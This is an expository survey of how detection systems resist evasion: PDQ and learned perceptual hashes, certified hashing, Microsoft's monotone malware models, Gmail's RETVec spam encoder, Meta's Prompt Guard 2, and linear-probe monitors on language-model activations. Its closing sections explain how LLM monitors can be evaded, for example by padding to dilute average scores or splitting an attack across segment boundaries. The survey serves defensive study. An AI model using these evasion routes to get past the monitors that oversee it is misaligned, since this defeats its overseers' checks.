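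To compare two pictures, a program counts the bits that differ between their hashes, a number called the *Hamming distance*. Meta recommends treating a distance of 31 or less as a match, which allows about 12% of the bits to differ. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much its brightness varies. Meta recommends discarding hashes with a score below 50, because the hashes of nearly blank pictures are unreliable.

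Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested PDQ for the Australian Federal Police with a threshold of 30 instead of 31. The two thresholds give the same matches for good-quality pictures, because the median splits the 256 numbers in half and each hash therefore has 128 ones. If two such hashes share c ones, they differ in 256 − 2c positions, which is an even number and so never 31.

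Some invariances follow from the steps. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles every B(k, l) and the median, so the hash stays the same as long as no pixel reaches the maximum brightness. Adding the same amount to every pixel can change only B(0, 0), so it flips at most two bits. A color change that leaves the grayscale version unchanged does not affect the hash.

For other edits, a tiny change can flip a bit in PDQ's last step if that bit's number is close to the median. But breaking a match takes at least 32 flips. Since the hash keeps 128 ones, at least 16 numbers have to move from above the median to below it, and another 16 the other way. How large an edit that takes depends on the picture, so the threshold of 31 doesn't guarantee that edits below any particular size will still match.

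### How well hashes tolerate ordinary edits

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, made seven edited versions of each of 250,000 photographs and compared their hashes with the originals'. They tested several hash functions, including PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash, which uses a trained neural network. The table gives the average share of hash bits that changed. For PDQ, two images match if at most 12.1% of their hash bits differ.

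| Edit | PDQ (fixed) | NeuralHash (learned) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger JPEG compression | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Enlargement by half | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Windows thumbnail | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| Small watermark | 10.3% | 5.5% |
| Slight crop | 32.6% | 6.1% |
| Added border | 39.5% | 7.6% |
| Mirroring | 49.8% | 28.2% |
| (Unrelated picture) | 50.0% | 49.7% |

PDQ tolerates edits that don't move the picture's content within the frame. Cropping the picture or adding a border moves that content, which changes the broad pattern of light and dark that PDQ records.

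Some pictures can fail to match even when the average is below the threshold. Dalins and colleagues tested PDQ on 225,887 images from ten police investigations. After conversion to another file format, 99.96% of images still matched the original. Adding a short text changed fewer than 20 bits of the hash in the vast majority of cases. But PDQ would have missed just over half of the images when a large, opaque logo was added in one corner. They call this an extreme case, and conclude that PDQ works well on images that nobody has altered to avoid detection.

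In police work, automatic matching also protects staff, because an investigator may have to look again at any copy the software fails to recognize. Dalins and colleagues conservatively estimate that these repeat exposures number in the hundreds of thousands a year in Australian law enforcement.

A fixed function's weaknesses follow closely from its formula, as mirroring shows. Reversing a picture from left to right changes the sign of B(k, l) when l is odd, which is true of half of the 256 numbers. The median is usually near zero, so most of those sign changes flip a bit. About 128 bits change, as many as differ between two unrelated pictures.

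A program can use the formula to work out the mirrored picture's hash by changing those signs, without processing the picture again. PDQ's software produces eight hashes per picture this way, for the four quarter-turns with and without mirroring. Comparing all eight makes matching invariant to these operations, apart from rounding.

The remedy requires up to eight times as many comparisons and gives each harmless picture eight chances of a false match. It also helps much less with edits that aren't on the list. When Dalins and colleagues used the extra hashes on cropped pictures, the closest hash was still about 57 bits away on average. Catching those pictures would require a threshold near 60, which would produce more false matches.

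McKeown and Buchanan found that their edits affected NeuralHash least, and suggested that learned hashes may be strong against unsophisticated users. However, *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking when it measured how well each hash separated altered copies from other pictures across 16 kinds of edit. The average AUC was 0.84 for NeuralHash, compared with 0.92 for PDQ and 0.93 for Microsoft's PhotoDNA, both fixed functions. These edits included noise, erased patches and strong color changes, which affected NeuralHash badly. Whether a fixed or a learned hash does better therefore depends on the edits tested.

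These comparisons tested ordinary edits, not attacks adapted to the hash. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found PDQ, PhotoDNA and NeuralHash more resistant to deliberate evasion than earlier studies had reported, but confirmed that some ordinary edits defeat PhotoDNA. Ofcom notes that perceptual hashing resists attack best when operators keep the function and the database secret, although public scrutiny could help researchers improve it. PDQ's code is public, so it can't rely on a secret function for protection.

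False matches are rare. McKeown and Buchanan found that the PDQ hashes of unrelated photographs differed by 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8.2, almost exactly what 256 coin tosses would give. For coin tosses, the chance of a distance of 31 or less is about 10⁻³⁷, yet the closest of their 50 million random pairs was only 10 bits apart. The pictures in such a pair must share much of their layout, so the main risk of false matches comes from pictures with similar layouts, whatever they depict.

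### Why matching can't recognize new material

A matching system flags a picture if its hash is close enough to any hash in a database, which covers only pictures that people have already judged harmful. The hash of a new harmful photograph will typically differ from every hash in the database by about 128 bits, just as a new harmless one's will, so raising the distance threshold would add false matches without separating the two.

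The hash also contains no information about what a picture means. In Ofcom's example, two different photographs of the same hamburger shouldn't match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. A learned classifier or a person therefore has to assess new material. Once a reviewer confirms that a picture is harmful, its hash can go into the database, and matching can find later copies without retraining a model.

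This arrangement makes the fixed part hard to replace. Hashes from different functions aren't comparable, so an operator who wants a better function has to recompute the whole database from the original pictures. The operator may not have kept them, and for some material keeping them would be illegal. Ofcom warns that changing the function could mean starting a new database from scratch. Without the original pictures, outsiders also often can't check whether one entered the database by mistake.

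### Hashes with certificates

Yang and colleagues built CertPHash, which they describe as the first perceptual hash with certified robustness. It is a neural network rather than a hand-designed function. It learns to reproduce the hashes of an existing function, such as PhotoDNA, and extra terms in its training penalize any change that could break a match or create a false one.

To certify a picture, a program replaces each pixel value with an interval containing every value the attacker could choose, then calculates the resulting intervals at each layer. If a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.47 and 0.53 and y between 0.17 and 0.23, its output must lie between 0.71 and 0.89. After the last layer, the program has a range for every number in the hash. If the most distant hash within those ranges is still within the matching threshold, no permitted change can break the match.

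The intervals can overestimate what an attacker can achieve, and the overestimates grow from layer to layer, so the network must be trained to keep them small. On 64-by-64-pixel photographs, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the method certified 100% of matches for CertPHash but only 0.01% for a network with ordinary adversarial training. When Yang and colleagues allowed attacks slightly larger than the certified limit, 1.0% succeeded against CertPHash, 68.8% against the adversarially trained network, and 89.2% against a network without either defense.

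A certificate is more useful for matching than for most classifiers because the unaltered original is available. Whoever adds the original to the database can calculate at that point which alterations the system is certain to catch.

The certified changes are still small. Yang and colleagues tested CertPHash on crops and rotations, with good results, but the proof doesn't cover those edits. Proving that an altered harmless picture can't match a harmful one was harder, and they did so only for handwritten digits with a four-layer network, at a rate of 95%. On photographs, attacks with larger changes produced a false match for 18.7% of pictures. The undated *RDPHash Slides* present another hash that did better than CertPHash on ordinary edits, but list certification as future work.

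### Microsoft Defender's monotone models

Microsoft's antivirus service is the best-documented case of a proven constraint in a deployed classifier. Microsoft's *Inside out* lists seven detection engines in the cloud and seven on the user's computer. The fixed parts include expert-written rules, heuristics for known malicious characteristics, and an emulator that runs a suspicious program in a simulated environment. Packed malware unpacks itself there, so the scanner can examine the contents. The emulator acts similarly to a canonicalizer, but without a proof that every packed version will unpack.

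The learned parts include small models that give a verdict on the user's computer within milliseconds, and deep networks in the cloud that read entire files within seconds. The monotone models also run in the cloud. They are logistic regressions, which calculate the probability that a file is malicious as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · x + b))),

where x lists the file's features. Training may not make any weight in w negative, so adding a feature can't lower p. Training still sets the size of each weight, which means that the fixed component here is a restriction on the learned model and not a separate stage in front of it.

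Microsoft acknowledged in a 2019 account that these models detect less malware overall than its unconstrained models. They are useful against malware with features that usually indicate a harmless file. For example, some attackers impersonate a registered business to obtain a trusted digital signature. The signature may make an ordinary model score the file as less likely to be malicious, but it doesn't affect a monotone model's score. Microsoft cites LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial companies in early 2019, as malware signed this way.

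By then Microsoft had deployed three monotone classifiers for different kinds of attack. One of them blocked malware that the rest of the system missed, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This evidence comes from real attackers who had months to adapt, whereas in most evasion experiments the researchers run the attacks themselves. It also fits the result of Incer and colleagues, whose proposal Microsoft followed. They found that a monotone model is more useful alongside an ordinary one than as a replacement for it.

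The figure doesn't measure the effect of the constraint, because any additional model will catch some files that the others miss, and Microsoft didn't report how many an unconstrained one would have caught. It also gave no false positive rate for the monotone models. Part of the protection comes from running them in the cloud, where Microsoft can observe any attempt by attackers to test a new version of their malware.

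The monotonicity theorem covers each monotone model but not necessarily the final verdict. Microsoft feeds its classifiers' scores into another model, called a *stacked ensemble*. Suppose the ensemble flags files whose average score is above 0.5, and a malicious file scores 0.8 with a monotone model and 0.9 with an ordinary one. Harmless additions can't lower the 0.8, but if they lower the 0.9 to 0.1, the average falls from 0.85 to 0.45 and the file gets through. The guarantee would hold for the whole system only if a high score from a monotone model were enough by itself to block a file.

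### Gmail's RETVec

In 2023, Google announced that Gmail's spam filter had switched to RETVec, a new way of turning text into numbers that Google designed to cope with disguised text. According to the company, the change improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%, and cut the model's use of TPUs, Google's AI processors, by 83%.

RETVec (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has a fixed encoder followed by a small learned stage. The encoder writes each character's Unicode number in 24-bit binary. It takes up to 16 characters per word, so every word becomes a list of 384 zeros and ones. Because it accepts any Unicode character, it needs no vocabulary.

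The learned stage, with about 230,000 parameters, compresses the 384 numbers into 256. Bursztein and colleagues trained it without spam labels, using words from 157 languages and versions of them with random typos, so that a misspelled word and its correct spelling produce similar numbers. The spam classifier, a larger learned model, then takes the resulting sequence of words as input.

The fixed encoder isn't invariant to disguises. The Latin "a" has the number 97 and the Cyrillic "а" has 1,072. In binary, these differ in four places, while "a" and "b" differ in only two, so the encoder puts the Cyrillic look-alike further from "a" than it puts "b". If a sender inserts a character at the start of a word, all the others move to new positions in the list. Any tolerance for such changes has to come from the learned stages, without a proof that it holds.

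The 38% in Google's announcement is probably a share of the spam that the old filter missed. Bursztein and colleagues report that on an internal test set, at a false positive rate of 0.80%, RETVec raised the share of spam caught by about 0.51 percentage points, and that this was 38% of the spam the old version would have missed. The old version must then have missed about 134 of every 10,000 spam emails and the new one about 83, which is a useful improvement in a filter that already caught nearly everything. A literal 38% rise in the detection rate would be possible only if the old filter had caught less than 73% of spam.

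Neither result measures the effect of the fixed encoder alone, because Google replaced the whole previous method, SentencePiece, which splits text into common fragments of words. The new filter differed in its encoder, its learned stage and its training on typos. TPU use also fell partly because the main classifier was smaller, which Google says RETVec made possible.

The laboratory experiments do separate the two stages. Bursztein and colleagues trained a small language model to sort news articles by topic and ran three kinds of character-level attack on 1,000 articles. The table gives the accuracy on unaltered articles and the average share of correct classifications that the attacks made wrong.

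| Text encoding | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| SentencePiece | 89.8% | 71.3% |
| Whole words from a fixed vocabulary | 89.4% | 63.9% |
| fastText (pretrained word vectors) | 92.6% | 56.3% |
| RETVec, fixed encoder only | 93.0% | 45.6% |
| RETVec, both stages | 93.7% | 44.8% |

Almost all of the improvement over SentencePiece came with the fixed encoder, and the learned stage lowered attack success by only 0.8 points more. This is surprisingly good for an encoder without any invariance. One possible reason is that a misspelled word keeps most of its characters in the encoding, while SentencePiece may break it into unrelated fragments. Part of the improvement came from working with whole words, but the encoder also beat both of the other word-based methods.

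The learned stage mattered more on random typos, making classifiers up to 15% more resilient. The attacks succeeded almost half the time against Bursztein and colleagues' best version. Spammers are less constrained than these attacks were, since they can rewrite a message completely.

RETVec lost little or no accuracy on unaltered text compared with SentencePiece. Across four datasets and three kinds of classifier, average accuracy was 88.0% with both stages, 86.5% with the encoder alone, and 85.8% with SentencePiece. Larger BERT models pretrained from scratch scored 79.6 on a standard set of language tasks with SentencePiece, 79.4 with the encoder alone, and 79.1 with both stages.

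RETVec isn't directly suitable for models that write text, because they have to choose each token from a list and RETVec doesn't have one. Bursztein and colleagues tried some alternatives without a clear result. If a filter for a language model used RETVec, the filter and the model would therefore represent the same message differently, and disguising the text might affect one more than the other.

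### Meta's Prompt Guard 2

Prompt Guard 2, which Meta released in 2025, checks text before it reaches a language model. It looks for *jailbreaks*, which are prompts meant to override the model's safety training, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material from other sources, such as web pages. It flags explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request itself is harmful.

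Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* (2025) reports a large improvement over the first version. The table gives recall, the share of attacks caught, at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts.

| Model | AUC (English) | Recall at 1% false positives | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
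| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

The developers simultaneously added training data, introduced a new training objective, and modified the tokenizer, the fixed program that splits text into tokens. The new tokenizer is meant to resist senders who insert spaces or break words into unusual fragments.

Meta attributes the rise in recall to the training objective, and the first version's figures make this plausible. Its AUC of 0.987 means that a random attack nearly always scored higher than a random harmless prompt, yet recall was only 21.2%. Both figures would hold if, for example, about 1.6% of harmless prompts scored higher than almost four-fifths of the attacks. To keep false positives at 1%, the threshold would then have to be higher than most attacks' scores. The main problem would be the extremely high scores of a small group of harmless prompts, and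 a better tokenizer wouldn't necessarily lower them.

The new objective addresses such prompts. For a classifier with two raw outputs, z₁ and z₂, the *energy* of an input is

E = −log(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)).

Large outputs make the energy strongly negative. Training penalizes strongly negative energy on harmless prompts, in addition to the usual penalty for wrong answers. This discourages the model from fitting its harmless training examples too closely, which Meta says makes it more precise on unfamiliar kinds of text.

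Still, nobody can tell from these results how much each change contributed, because Meta didn't publish a version with the new objective and the old tokenizer, or the reverse. The recall figures come from a private benchmark that tests whether the classifier recognizes new types of attack, and Meta doesn't report results for prompts altered with spaces or fragments. The tokenizer might be highly effective against such alterations without affecting the 97.5% recall figure.

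A fair test would compare two classifiers trained on the same data with the same objective but different tokenizers. It would include ordinary prompts, prompts altered in the ways the new tokenizer is meant to handle, and attacks designed for each classifier. A similar experiment with the production spam filter would show how much RETVec's encoder contributes there.

Meta also tested the classifiers in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which AI agents carry out tasks while exposed to prompt injections. At thresholds that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, the first version prevented 67.6% of attacks and the larger new one prevented 81.2%. Three competing detectors prevented between 12.9% and 22.2%. Meta warns in the model card that adversaries may develop attacks specifically to get past the classifier.

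### Where guarantees are possible in language-model monitors

Prompt Guard 2 is a small text classifier that returns only a label. Other filters, such as the one Kumar and colleagues built with Llama 2, use a full language model with written instructions. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also check the responses of the model they protect. In all these designs, training determines how the filter tells harmful text from harmless text, while the fixed parts mostly prepare the text or combine scores.

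Meta documents two fixed parts of Prompt Guard 2, the modified tokenizer and a rule for long inputs, and gives no proof for either. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation recommends splitting a longer prompt into segments and scanning them in parallel, so that the classifier can find an attack anywhere in the prompt.

This rule provides a limited guarantee if the system cuts the segments from the start of the prompt and flags the prompt whenever it flags a segment. Text added at the end can't change a full segment before it, so if the classifier flagged that segment, the prompt stays flagged. The guarantee doesn't cover the last, partly filled segment. It also doesn't cover text added at the beginning, which moves all the boundaries and may split an attack between two segments.

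As with erase-and-check, every extra segment is another chance of a false positive, and a document of 10,000 tokens has 20 segments.

A monitor can also read a language model's *activations*, the numbers that the model computes internally as it processes each token. A *linear probe*, the simplest version, calculates a score for token t as

s_t = w · h_t + b,

where h_t is the list of activations at one layer. Developers fit w and b to labeled examples. If the list has 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 learned parameters, and it adds almost no computing time because the model has to calculate the activations anyway.

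The probe's response to a change in the activations is easy to bound, since its Lipschitz constant is the length of w. But the front end here is the language model itself, which is learned and has no useful bound on how far a change in the text can move the activations. A look-alike letter changes the tokens, and the activations may then change by any amount. One advantage of the probe over a separate filter is that it works from the same tokens as the model it protects.

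The rule for combining the token scores is a fixed part that can carry a proof. Most language models that generate text process it from left to right, so the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If the monitor uses the highest score,

f = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_n),

then adding tokens at the end leaves all the earlier scores unchanged and can't lower f. This is the same reasoning that protects MalSets from added code, and it holds for any probe, however its developers trained it. It doesn't hold for text inserted earlier in the conversation, which can change every later activation.

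A sender can lower the average score by adding harmless text. Suppose a request contains 50 tokens that score 4 and 50 that score −1, for an average of 1.5. If the sender adds 900 harmless tokens that score −1, the average falls to −0.75, but the maximum is still 4. However, a monitor that uses the maximum can flag a long, harmless conversation because of one unusual token. If it has a false alarm on one token in 100,000, and errors are independent, it would flag about 10% of harmless conversations of 10,000 tokens.
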